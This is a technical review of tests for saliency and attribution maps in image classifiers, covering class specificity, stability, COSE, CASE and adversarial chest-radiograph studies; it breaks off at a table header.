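A map can be stable simply because it hardly depends on the class. Stability tests can't detect this, because they leave the predicted class the same. Suppose that a classifier assigns an image $x$ to class A and an altered image $x'$ to class B. A researcher can explain each image for either class, which gives four maps:

| | Target class A | Target class B |
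|---|---|---|
| Image $x$, predicted class A | $M_A(x)$ | $M_B(x)$ |
| Image $x'$, predicted class B | $M_A(x')$ | $M_B(x')$ |

A test of class specificity compares two maps in the same row. A test of responsiveness usually compares $M_A(x)$ with $M_B(x')$, so the image and the target class both change:

$$M_B(x') - M_A(x) = \underbrace{M_B(x') - M_A(x')}_{\text{new target class}} + \underbrace{M_A(x') - M_A(x)}_{\text{new image}}$$

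If both the image and the target class change, the gradient of a linear classifier changes only because of the class, while the output of a procedure that only traces outlines changes only because of the image. A test that uses the same image is easier to interpret because only the target class changes.

### Logits and probabilities

The result of the same-image test depends on whether the maps explain logits or probabilities. The gradient of a probability compares the target class with a weighted average of all the classes, including the target itself. Taking the target's own term out of that average gives

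$$\nabla P_t = P_t(1-P_t)\Big( \nabla S_t - \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s \nabla S_s \Big), \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{P_s}{1 - P_t}$$

The weights $\alpha_s$ add up to 1, and the most probable rivals get the most weight. The factor in front rescales the whole map without changing its pattern. A probability map therefore shows the target's logit gradient minus a weighted average of its rivals' logit gradients. *Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) calls this a weighted contrast and shows that it also applies to gradient times input and to Grad-CAM without its final ReLU.

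For example, suppose an image has three pixels, which show fur, pointed ears and a long muzzle. Fur raises the logits for "cat" and "dog" equally, and the logit for "sofa" is constant.

| Target class | Probability | Gradient of the logit | Gradient of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.6 | (5, 2, 0) | (0.30, 0.48, −0.36) |
| Dog | 0.3 | (5, 0, 2) | (0.15, −0.36, 0.42) |
| Sofa | 0.1 | (0, 0, 0) | (−0.45, −0.12, −0.06) |

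Fur dominates the logit maps for both the cat and the dog, which have a cosine similarity of 0.86. In the probability maps, ears count for the cat and against the dog, and the similarity is −0.73. Taking absolute values raises the similarity of the probability maps to 0.96, so they look more alike than the logit maps do.

With only two classes, the signed probability maps are exact opposites and the absolute ones are identical, because the two probabilities sum to one. This is approximately true whenever two classes have nearly all the probability. Signed probability maps can therefore pass a test of class specificity, and absolute ones can fail it, for this reason alone.

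Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, saw this pattern in a VGG-16 trained to recognise 200 bird species. They chose images for which the second-ranked species had a probability above 0.1. The logit maps for the top two species differed mainly in intensity, while the probability maps were almost complementary. The probability maps were also clearly better at finding what separates the two species. When the researchers blurred everything except the pixels with positive Grad-CAM scores for the second species, its share of the top two species' combined probability rose from 0.288 to 0.461 with logit maps and to 0.759 with probability maps.

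Whether it is better to explain logits or probabilities depends on the purpose. A logit map shows what raises the score for "cat", including whatever also raises the score for "dog". *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that methods related to Grad-CAM did better with probabilities, methods such as Integrated Gradients did better with logits, and gradient methods varied. Many users don't make this choice deliberately. Wang and Wang point out that classifiers in PyTorch, a common software library, usually omit the softmax, so popular tools explain the logits even for methods designed for probabilities.

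### Adding the same function to every logit

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, identified a more basic problem with logit maps. If we add any function $g(x)$ to every logit, the probabilities stay the same:

$$\frac{e^{S_c + g}}{\sum_k e^{S_k + g}} = \frac{e^{g}\, e^{S_c}}{e^{g} \sum_k e^{S_k}} = P_c$$

But every logit gradient changes from $\nabla S_c$ to $\nabla S_c + \nabla g$. In the example above, a function $g$ with gradient (0, 0, 20) would change the cat's logit map to (5, 2, 20), the dog's to (5, 0, 22) and the sofa's to (0, 0, 20). All three would highlight the muzzle, although the classifier's probabilities would stay the same for every image.

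*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes a VGG19 altered so that every logit depends strongly on one corner of the last pooling layer, with no effect on the probabilities. After the alteration, the logit heatmaps highlighted the upper left corner of the image, while the probability heatmaps did not change.

That network was altered deliberately, but ordinary training doesn't directly control $g$ either, because the usual loss depends only on the probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore asked why the logit maps of ordinary networks look sensible. They hypothesised that a logit acts roughly like the logarithm of how common an image is within its class, so its gradient shows which changes would make the image more typical. To test this, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with an extra loss term that encouraged this behaviour. The gradient maps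 became more structured, while training that weakened the behaviour made them less structured. The extra term also reduced accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%.

The component common to all classes may be small in practice. Eriksson and colleagues subtracted the average map of all the other bird species from each Grad-CAM map. This would have removed any such component, but the maps hardly changed. The top two species' maps were therefore probably similar because of evidence that those two species share.

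### Guided backpropagation

*Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2020) compared the maps for each image's most and least likely classes. The table shows the correlation between the two maps, averaged over two networks and two collections of photographs.

| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.99 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.52 |
| Plain gradient | 0.46 |
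| Grad-CAM | 0.01 |
| Occlusion | −0.10 |

The least likely class should share little evidence with the most likely one, so this is an easy test. Even the plain gradient did only moderately well, perhaps because the gradients for all classes travel back through the same active units. Guided backpropagation gave almost the same map for both classes.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain why. They start with a network that has one convolutional layer and random weights. Let $y$ be a small patch of the image, $w_i$ the weights of filter $i$, and $V_i$ the weight with which that filter's response to the patch counts towards the target class. The patch's part of the map is then proportional to

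$$\sum_i h(V_i)\; \mathbb{1}[w_i \cdot y > 0]\; w_i$$

For the plain gradient, $h(V) = V$, and for guided backpropagation, $h(V) = \max(V, 0)$. Only filters that respond positively to the patch contribute. If the filters are random, the average of those filters points in the direction of the patch, because the components perpendicular to it cancel. Guided backpropagation adds these filters with positive weights, so the sum resembles the patch. The plain gradient uses positive and negative weights, which cancel and leave noise.

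The target class affects the sum only through $V_i$. With many filters, the positive parts of $V_i$ have about the same average for every class, so guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the image whichever class the user chooses. Nie and colleagues estimate that on the order of 1,000 filters of 3 by 3 colour pixels are enough to keep the error below 0.1.

Nie and colleagues expect only a partial reconstruction of the input image in a trained network, because its filters are not random. In a trained VGG-16, the guided backpropagation maps of a tabby cat were almost the same for the highest logit and for randomly chosen logits, while the plain gradient maps differed greatly.

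### Relevance rules

Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) have the same weakness for a different reason. Under the $z^+$ rule, each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions, and negative contributions get nothing. Passing relevance down one layer is then the same as multiplying it by a matrix without negative entries. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1:

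$$C = c\,\gamma^\top, \qquad Cv = c\,(\gamma^\top v)$$

Here $v$ is the relevance at the top of the network and depends on the target class. The product $\gamma^\top v$ is a single number, so the class can change the scale of the map but not its pattern $c$.

Suppose every layer has two units. In each layer, the first unit passes 70% of its relevance to input 1 and 30% to input 2, while the second passes 40% to input 1 and 60% to input 2. The explanation for "cat" starts with all the relevance on the first unit, and the explanation for "dog" starts with all of it on the second.

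| Layers passed | Relevance for "cat" | Relevance for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) |

Sixt and colleagues found that a VGG-16's LRP maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically identical on a photograph containing a cat and a dog. Convolutional layers slow the convergence of maps for different classes because each filter mixes only nearby positions, but the convergence was still considerable in a ResNet-50.

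The simplest version of LRP doesn't have this problem. It is equivalent to gradient times input in networks that use only linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling, and it keeps negative contributions. DeepLIFT also avoids the problem because it lets positive and negative contributions mix. When Sixt and colleagues separated the two, DeepLIFT's maps converged as well.

Guided backpropagation and Rectified Gradient apply an extra threshold during the backward pass, so the argument about matrices doesn't cover them. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a theory that covers both methods and LRP. In this theory, the methods behave as they do because their attributions become more aligned with the input layer by layer. A change near the output can alter the map only if it disrupts this alignment.

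A map that barely depends on the class isn't necessarily stable either, since Dombrowski and colleagues could manipulate guided backpropagation and LRP maps too.

### The top two classes

*CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025; revised 2026) compared the maps for the two highest-ranked classes by measuring the share of the top 5% of pixels that they had in common. A method passed if the median overlap was significantly below 50%. The study sampled 1,000 ImageNet photographs for each of four networks and kept the ones that the network classified correctly.

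The paper that introduces CASE reports tests of it alongside Grad-CAM and four related methods. For DenseNet-201, it reports maps from both the last convolutional layer and the normalisation layer just before the classifier.

| Method | ConvNeXt-Large | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | DenseNet-201, last convolution | DenseNet-201, normalisation layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |
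| Ablation-CAM | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| LayerCAM | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Grad-CAM++ | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Score-CAM | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| CASE | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The test is lenient because a method could pass with a median overlap of 45%, while two random maps would overlap by only 5%. It is also coarse because the top 5% of a Grad-CAM map covers about two and a half cells of the 7 by 7 grid in a ResNet-50's last convolutional layer. None of these methods works at the pixel level, so the results don't directly apply to gradient maps.

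For DenseNet-201, four of the six results reverse when the layer changes. Williamson and colleagues attribute this to sparse, selective features in the last convolution, where fewer than 20 channels were active for the average class. But that convolution has only 32 channels, so 20 active channels is not especially sparse. The classifier also receives 1,888 channels from earlier layers, which maps from the last convolution omit. Those maps passed the test, while most maps from the normalisation layer, which cover all 1,920 channels, failed.

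CASE passes partly because of how it works. It takes the gradient $\gamma_u$ of the target class's logit at the chosen layer and removes the part that points in the same direction as $\bar\gamma$, the average gradient of the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target:

$$\gamma_u^{\perp} = \gamma_u - \frac{\gamma_u \cdot \bar\gamma}{\|\bar\gamma\|^2}\, \bar\gamma$$

If we apply this to the cat and the dog, with each as the other's only rival, the gradients become (0.69, 2, −1.72) and (0.69, −1.72, 2), and their cosine similarity changes from 0.86 to −0.86. With a single rival, the sign always reverses, so the more similar two classes' gradients are, the more opposed CASE makes them. The real method averages over three classes, which weakens the effect.

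### Could the two classes share their evidence?

The two highest-ranked classes are often closely related and share evidence. In that case, overlapping logit maps are correct. Williamson and colleagues agree that maps for unrelated classes should differ more than maps for related ones, but they apply the same 50% threshold to every pair in their test.

Shared evidence probably accounts for some of the failures. Grad-CAM failed on three of the four networks when the test compared the top two classes, but its maps were almost uncorrelated when Li and colleagues compared the most and least likely classes. Shared evidence can't explain every failure, though, because changing only the layer reversed the result for DenseNet-201.

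Requiring maps to differ between classes can also make them less informative about the prediction, because the network's confidence can depend more on evidence the classes share than on evidence that separates them. When Williamson and colleagues removed the 5% of pixels each method ranked highest, a VGG-19's confidence fell by an average of 0.132 with CASE, 0.147 with Score-CAM and 0.154 with LayerCAM.

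### Patches that belong to a known class

Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, avoided the problem of shared evidence by generating the evidence themselves. They started with an image of random noise and optimised a patch within it to raise the network's output for class A, while penalising any change the patch caused in the output for class B. A map for class B should therefore assign the patch no importance.

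In one experiment, they put two such patches in each image, one for each class, and measured how much the maps for the two classes overlapped inside the patches. A score of 1 means the maps are identical there, and 0 means the attribution moves completely from one patch to the other. In another experiment, each image contained only the patch for class A. They calculated how much the patch stood out from the rest of the map for each class, then correlated the two results across images. Lower is better in both columns.

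| Method | Two patches: overlap | One patch: correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Plain gradient | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.56 | 0.98 |

Extremal Perturbation searches for the smallest region that preserves the class score. It separated the classes almost perfectly when both patches were present, but when only one was present, it tended to select that one. Grad-CAM was the only method in the table that did well in both experiments.

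The overlap is easier to interpret than the correlation, which can be 1 even when a method separates the classes well. This would happen if the method always gave the patch a tenth as much prominence for class B as for class A.

The plain gradient's scores aren't necessarily mistakes, because a patch can have no effect as a whole even though its individual pixels do. If the output for class B is $x_1 - x_2$ and the patch raises both pixels by 1, the output stays the same. The gradient is still correctly (1, −1), because changing either pixel alone would change the output. These images also look nothing like photographs, so the network may process them unusually.

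### Misclassified photographs

When a network misclassifies a photograph, users can compare the maps for the true class and the predicted one. In an example from Wang and Wang, their network gave a photograph of an albatross a probability of 0.731 for northern fulmar and 0.221 for albatross. The Grad-CAM logit maps highlighted the bird for both species. Blurring the pixels that the albatross logit map marked as evidence against "albatross" lowered the albatross probability to 0.013, while blurring those that the probability map marked raised it to 0.835. This is only one picture, but it suggests that a probability map is more useful than a logit map for finding out why one species scored higher than the other.

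Maps can also reveal errors that come from relying on the wrong object. Li and colleagues found photographs of people with motorbikes in which the Grad-CAM map highlighted the motorbike as evidence for "person". The same network also predicted "person" for a photograph that contained only a motorbike. A map that highlights the motorbike in both cases may be faithful, even though only one of the predictions is correct.

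### Counterfactual pairs

A counterfactual pair, two images that are identical except for one deliberate change, is a better test than two unrelated photographs, which differ in so many ways that almost any method will give them different maps. Li and colleagues built counterfactual pairs by pasting objects, such as an aeroplane, into pictures of scenes. They trained a network to name the scene, and because every type of object appeared in every type of scene, the object didn't help the network do so.

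The area the object covers should therefore get a lower score when the object is present than when the scene is visible there. The table shows how often the score was higher instead, which would happen in 50% of the pairs if the maps were random.

| Method | ResNet50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 9.0% | 19.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 11.2% | 12.4% |
| Guided backpropagation | 20.1% | 2.7% |

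The plain gradient did best on this test despite its mediocre results for class specificity. However, both images in a pair have the same correct scene, so the test measures how maps handle an irrelevant object rather than a new class.

A class-changing pair needs an edit that changes the network's prediction. *Counterfactual-based Saliency Map* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) searches for such an edit and uses it to explain why the network chose one class rather than another, so its map depends on both classes by design. Testing an existing method with a class-changing pair would require all four maps from the start of this section, because comparing only the maps for the predicted classes mixes the effect of the edit with the effect of changing the target class.

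### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image altered, usually too faintly for a person to notice, to make a network predict the wrong class. Nielsen and colleagues want attribution maps to reveal such attacks, but there may be little reason to expect an attack to change the map for a fixed target class.

Suppose a linear classifier takes colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, which have 150,528 values between 0 and 1, and its weights for classes A and B differ by 0.01 at every value, sometimes in favour of A and sometimes B. An attacker who moves every value by 0.01 in B's favour raises B's logit relative to A's by $150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 \approx 15$, which is enough to overturn a very confident prediction. The gradient of each logit stays the same. In a gradient times input map of the difference between the logits, each score changes by only 0.0001, which is 2% for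 a value of 0.5.

The map for the predicted class changes because the target switches from A to B. But it doesn't move to an object of class B, since the image contains none. The attack works through a tiny contribution from every pixel, so a faithful map would be spread across the whole image.

Deep networks are nonlinear, so an attack can also change the gradient. A changed gradient alone doesn't show that the map responds to the change of class, because equally faint changes to the image can transform a map while the predicted class stays the same. A fair test would compare the attack's effect on the map with that of a class-preserving change of the same size. COSE and the prediction-saliency correlation, two measures of how well changes in the map match changes in the prediction, take both cases into account.

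## What do studies find when they test both cases together?

The studies that COSE and the prediction-saliency correlation come from both tested image changes that preserve the class and changes that alter it, but they used very different images. The COSE study used ordinary edits such as flips and brightness changes, while the other study searched for changes that would make the maps fail. Grad-CAM did best in the COSE study but, by one measure, worst in the other.

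### How COSE works

Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023), in *COSE*, altered photographs in 13 ways. Five were geometric: two kinds of flip, horizontal and vertical shifts of up to 32 pixels, and rotations of up to 135 degrees. The other eight were photometric, such as blurring or changing the contrast, which alter pixel values but don't move objects. Daroya and colleagues also trained the networks on images altered in these ways, so that the altered test images would resemble the training images.

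They sorted the pairs of original and altered images by whether the predicted class had changed. Before comparing the two maps, they undid any geometric change, so the map of a flipped photograph was flipped back. If $M'(tx)$ is the altered image's map after this step, their two measures are

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{\text{same class}} \mathrm{SSIM}\big(M(x),\, M'(tx)\big)$$

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{\text{new class}} \Big(1 - \mathrm{SSIM}\big(M(x),\, M'(tx)\big)\Big)$$

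where $N$ and $K$ are the numbers of pairs. Consistency measures stability and sensitivity measures responsiveness. The sensitivity average also includes pairs of maps that show the same unaltered image but come from the finished network and a partly trained version of it, if the two versions predict different classes. COSE is the harmonic mean of the two measures:

$$\mathrm{COSE} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{sensitivity} \cdot \text{consistency}}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{consistency}} \times 100\%$$

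For example, suppose two class-preserving pairs have SSIMs of 0.9 and 0.7, and two class-changing pairs have SSIMs of 0.6 and 0.4. Consistency is 0.8 and sensitivity is 0.5. COSE is their harmonic mean, 61.5%, which is lower than the ordinary mean of 65% because the harmonic mean gives more weight to the lower value. A map that never changes has a consistency of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, so its COSE is 0. A map of random numbers redrawn for each image has a consistency of about 0, so its COSE is also about 0.

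If the average SSIM is the same value $s$ whether or not the class changes, consistency is $s$, sensitivity is $1-s$, and COSE is $2s(1-s)$, which is never more than 50%. A COSE above 50% therefore means that the maps were more similar, on average, when the class stayed the same than when it changed. A COSE below 50% can occur whether or not this is true. For example, a consistency of 0.9 and a sensitivity of 0.3 give a COSE of only 45%, although the average SSIM falls from 0.9 to 0.7 when the class changes.

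### COSE scores

The study covered seven attribution methods, eight models and five datasets: small photographs (CIFAR-10), everyday objects, flowers, satellite images and 200 species of birds. Two of the methods are variants of Integrated Gradients. Blur IG follows a path of increasingly blurred images, and Guided IG chooses its path pixel by pixel, starting with the smallest derivatives. A third method, Grad-CAM++, adds second-order gradients to Grad-CAM. The table gives average scores using SSIM as the similarity measure, then using Spearman rank correlation, which Daroya and colleagues tried as an alternative.

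| Method | COSE with SSIM | COSE with Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 64.66% | 77.84% |
| Blur IG | 63.23% | 62.91% |
| Integrated Gradients | 61.33% | 59.60% |
| LIME | 60.11% | 66.88% |
| SmoothGrad | 57.94% | 58.65% |
| Guided IG | 54.73% | 56.03% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 54.59% | 56.41% |

Grad-CAM had the best SSIM-based score in 65% of the 40 model-dataset combinations, and Blur IG did in 22.5%, but the differences between the leading methods are small. Grad-CAM's average implies that its SSIM was at least 0.29 higher when the class stayed the same, while SmoothGrad's implies a difference of at least 0.16.

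Every method had a higher average score on transformers than on convolutional networks in all five datasets. Daroya and colleagues suggest this is because attention gives a transformer a view of the whole image. But the convolutional average combines the older ResNet50 with the newer ConvNeXt. For Grad-CAM++, ConvNeXt scored higher than both transformers on every dataset, and ResNet50 lowered the average. The transformers' advantage may therefore be due less to attention than to the difference between older and newer networks.

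Most methods did worst on the birds. For the ResNet50, Grad-CAM scored 44.01% on that dataset and Integrated Gradients scored 60.05%. Grad-CAM scored about 62% on each of the other datasets. Daroya and colleagues think Grad-CAM highlights areas too large to pick out the details that separate species. But the small changes in the maps may have been correct, because the same evidence can support similar species. The test that accompanies CASE has the same problem.

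### Do larger changes alter the maps whatever the class?

Strong edits are more likely than weak ones to change the predicted class. They may also be more likely to change the map, even if the map doesn't depend on the class. COSE doesn't match the two groups of pairs by edit strength, so it can count a response to the edit as a response to the new class.

Suppose a procedure only traces outlines, and the SSIM between its maps before and after an edit is 0.8 for weak edits and 0.3 for strong ones. The class stays the same in 90 of 100 weakly edited pairs and 40 of 100 strongly edited pairs.

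| | Same class | New class | Consistency | Sensitivity | COSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak edits | 90 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 32% |
| Strong edits | 40 | 60 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 42% |
| All pairs | 130 | 70 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 64% |

The outline tracer scores below 50% at each strength, as it should, because its maps ignore the class. But its overall score is 64%, about the same as Grad-CAM's average in the study.

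The study contains some evidence that this happens with real maps. Daroya and colleagues write that stronger edits lowered consistency and raised sensitivity, mostly for photometric changes, but the caption of their plot gives the opposite direction. If the text is right, the maps changed more under stronger edits even when the class stayed the same. Some edits were extreme. In the PyTorch code the study adapted, the lowest brightness setting leaves an image with 1% of its original brightness.

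Daroya and colleagues also measured how the similarity of the maps correlated with the model's accuracy on the altered images. The correlation should be positive if maps change mainly when an edit disrupts the model. It was 0.33 for LIME and 0.22 for Grad-CAM, close to zero for Integrated Gradients and Blur IG, and about −0.3 for SmoothGrad and Guided IG. These figures appear to combine all the models and datasets, so differences between datasets could explain some of the correlations, including the negative ones. Even the positive correlations are weak. Accuracy accounts for about 11% of the variation in similarity for LIME and 5% for Grad-CAM.

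Comparing class-preserving and class-changing pairs that received the same edit at the same strength would remove most of the problem.

### Does SSIM favour coarse maps?

Noise lowers the SSIM between two maps because it reduces their covariance. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2022) proves that an uncorrelated random process can minimise the SSIM between two maps. A noisy method therefore looks unstable when the class stays the same and responsive when the class changes.

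COSE penalises a method that produces only noise, but a little noise can raise the score of a method whose maps are too stable. If the average SSIM is 0.8 when the class stays the same and 0.7 when it changes, COSE is 44%. If adding random specks to every map multiplied all the SSIMs by 0.7, the averages would fall to 0.56 and 0.49, and COSE would rise to 53%, even though the gap between the two cases would be smaller and the maps would contain no new information.

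Grad-CAM's lead over the next-best method grew from 1.4 percentage points with SSIM to 11 with Spearman correlation, so the choice of SSIM doesn't explain its first place. But any measure that compares maps pixel by pixel gives coarse maps an advantage in consistency. For example, suppose two fine maps share the same coarse pattern, and each contains independent noise with the same variance as the pattern. Their correlation is 0.5. Averaging each map over blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, to produce a 7 by 7 grid, divides the noise variance by 1,024 and raises the correlation to 0.999. If a change of class moves the coarse pattern, the averaged maps still show it, so blurring can improve stability with little loss of responsiveness. A fairer comparison would first average every method's maps down to the same grid.

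### What do the training checkpoints add?

Daroya and colleagues included partly trained networks because a map should also change when the model does. These saved versions of a real network are more realistic than the networks with random weights that other tests use. But comparing maps from two versions of a network doesn't show how a map responds to a change in the image, and these comparisons count only toward the sensitivity average. COSE doesn't check that maps stay similar when two versions predict the same class.

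Methods whose maps vary between any two sets of weights can therefore gain an advantage. For one example image, the finished network's SmoothGrad map had a sensitivity score of 0.85 against the untrained network and 0.42 against the 30% trained version. The corresponding scores were 0.69 and 0.26 for Grad-CAM, and 0.38 and 0.10 for Grad-CAM++. SmoothGrad's higher scores could mean that its maps follow the network's learning more closely, or just that fine-grained maps differ more between networks.

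The result also depends on the proportion of each kind of pair. If a method has an average sensitivity of 0.4 for altered images and 0.7 for partly trained networks, the combined value is 0.55 with equal numbers of both and 0.46 with four times as many altered images as partly trained networks. Reporting the two averages separately would avoid this dependence.

### A newer test of natural changes

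A later study gives some support to the stability half of this result. In *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) tested four methods on four networks. They rotated images by 15 degrees, shifted them by 20 pixels, brightened them, added noise or applied strong JPEG compression, and kept only the pairs of original and changed images for which the predicted class stayed the same. Grad-CAM was the most stable method for every network on all three datasets. The table shows the ImageNet results.

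| Method | SSIM | Rescaled Spearman | Overlap of top 100 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 |

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar rescaled the rank correlations to run from 0 to 1, so unrelated maps score 0.5. As ordinary correlations, the 0.603 for Integrated Gradients is about 0.21 and the 0.966 for Grad-CAM is about 0.93. The overlap is the number of shared top scores divided by the number that appear in either top 100. Two Grad-CAM maps therefore shared roughly 48 of their top 100, and two Integrated Gradients maps shared roughly 11.

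They attribute Grad-CAM's stability to its coarse grid, which acts as a low-pass filter. They also conclude that geometric changes disturb maps more than noise does, but they compared the maps without rotating them back, so even a perfectly equivariant method would have looked unstable.

The number of pairs behind these results is unclear. The paper reports that an average of 63.3% of the ImageNet pairs kept their class across the five changes. But the highest rates it gives for each change, across all networks and datasets, average only 41%, so the two sets of figures can't both be right. On another dataset, COCO, the networks had a new final layer and no further training, so their predictions were probably arbitrary. JPEG compression disturbed the maps slightly less than noise and brightness changes did, but this comparison has the same problem.

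### Chest radiographs

In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024) looked for images on which the maps would mislead a radiologist. They trained two networks, a ResNet-152 and a DenseNet-121, to detect five findings on chest radiographs, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. They reserved 202 of the dataset's 191,229 frontal images for testing.

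They measured the networks' performance by AUC, the probability that a network scores a random image with the finding higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and both networks started at 0.88.

In the first test, Zhang and colleagues optimised faint changes to each image to reverse the prediction while keeping the map the same. The AUC fell to between 0.01 and 0.05, so the networks ranked the images almost exactly backwards, but the maps stayed similar to the originals, with average SSIMs of 0.76 to 0.88. In one example, the predicted probability of atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, fell from 67.1% to 2% with little change in the maps.

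The second test used changes optimised to move the highlights to a square in the top right corner while keeping the prediction the same. The AUC stayed at 0.88. The average SSIM between old and new maps ranged from 0.32 to 0.54, although the paper's text gives 0.51 as the maximum.

Their prediction-saliency correlation (PSC) compares the two kinds of change across images:

$$\mathrm{PSC} = \mathrm{corr}\big( D(p_i, p_i'),\; D(m_i, m_i') \big)$$

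Here $p_i$ and $m_i$ are the prediction and the map for image $i$, and $p_i'$ and $m_i'$ are those for the altered image. $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. A PSC of 1 means that the change in the map increases exactly linearly with the change in the prediction. Zhang and colleagues regard values above 0.5 as high.

The table gives the results for DenseNet-121. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, and XRAI adds up Integrated Gradients scores over regions of the image.

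| Method | Prediction reversed: SSIM with old map | PSC | Prediction kept: SSIM with old map | SSIM with target | PSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| Gradient times input | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.12 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
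| SmoothGrad | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| XRAI | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.09 |

For all seven methods, the map changed less when the prediction reversed than when it stayed the same. The paper summarises the highest correlations as 0.25 and 0.12, slightly below the highest values in its detailed results. A similar experiment on brain scans led to the same conclusions.

These results show only that such images exist. The optimisation was designed to break the link between map and prediction, so we can't infer how common such images are or how closely the two are linked on ordinary radiographs.

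A faithful map also doesn't have to change in the way the first test requires, because each finding has its own output and the map explains the same output before and after the prediction reverses. But a radiologist who sees nearly the same map with a probability of 67% and with one of 2% can't use the map to tell which prediction to trust.

### What does the correlation measure?

The PSC is hard to interpret because Zhang and colleagues calculated it separately for each test. In the second test, the optimisation kept every prediction almost constant, which left hardly any variation for the maps to correlate with. The PSC was therefore likely to be near zero however the maps changed.

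Combining the two tests can produce a strong negative correlation between changes in predictions and changes in maps, even if the correlation within each test is close to zero. This can happen if predictions change by about 0.6 and maps by about 0.1 in one test, while predictions change by about 0.01 and maps by about 0.4 in the other.

A correlation also ignores the size of the changes. If three predictions change by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and their maps by 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003, the PSC is 1, even though the changes in the maps are too small to see. The PSC is therefore more useful alongside the SSIMs than on its own.

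It doesn't rank the methods reliably either. In the first test, Integrated Gradients scored 0.25 on the DenseNet but only 0.04 on the ResNet. The 95% confidence interval for a PSC of 0.25 runs from 0.12 to 0.38, so most of the differences between methods could be due to chance.

### The commercial prototype and the radiologists

Zhang and colleagues also tested a research prototype from a commercial vendor without access to its internal workings. They altered images using three networks of their own and gave the altered images to the prototype. Its AUC fell by 8.6%, while its maps kept an SSIM above 0.88 with the original maps. This is weaker evidence than the first test, because AUC could fall modestly while most predictions hardly changed, and most maps should then stay the same too. But the test does show that altered images can affect a system even when the people making them can't see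 how it works.

Two radiologists who co-authored the study then tried to pick the altered radiograph in each of 270 pairs of originals and altered versions, after practising on 150 labelled pairs. The one with 15 years of experience was right 121 times (44.8%), and the one with two years was right 63 times (23.3%). The paper concludes that the alterations are hard to spot and suggests that experience helps.

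Guessing would give about 135 correct answers out of 270, with a typical deviation of about 8. A score of 121 is compatible with guessing, so it supports the claim that the alterations are hard to see. But 63 is far too low to be explained by chance. If the radiologist who scored 63 chose an image from every pair, they could apparently tell the two kinds apart but mistook the originals for the altered ones. Reversing every answer would have given 76.7%. Alternatively, the count may treat unanswered pairs as wrong. Neither explanation suggests that the more experienced radiologist was better at seeing the alterations.

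### Stability and class specificity together

Recent studies have measured the two properties in other ways. Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, compared Grad-CAM maps from networks trained with three different losses. Cross-entropy is the usual training loss for classifiers. Supervised contrastive loss and triplet loss train a network to place images of the same class close together in its internal representation.

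They measured continuity, their term for stability, as the SSIM between maps before and after adding faint Gaussian noise to the image. They measured contrastivity as the SSIM between the maps for the predicted class and a randomly chosen class on the same image, where lower is better. This tests class specificity rather than responsiveness. The table shows the results for a ResNet-50 on a 50-class subset of ImageNet.

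| Training loss | Accuracy | SSIM after noise | SSIM between classes |
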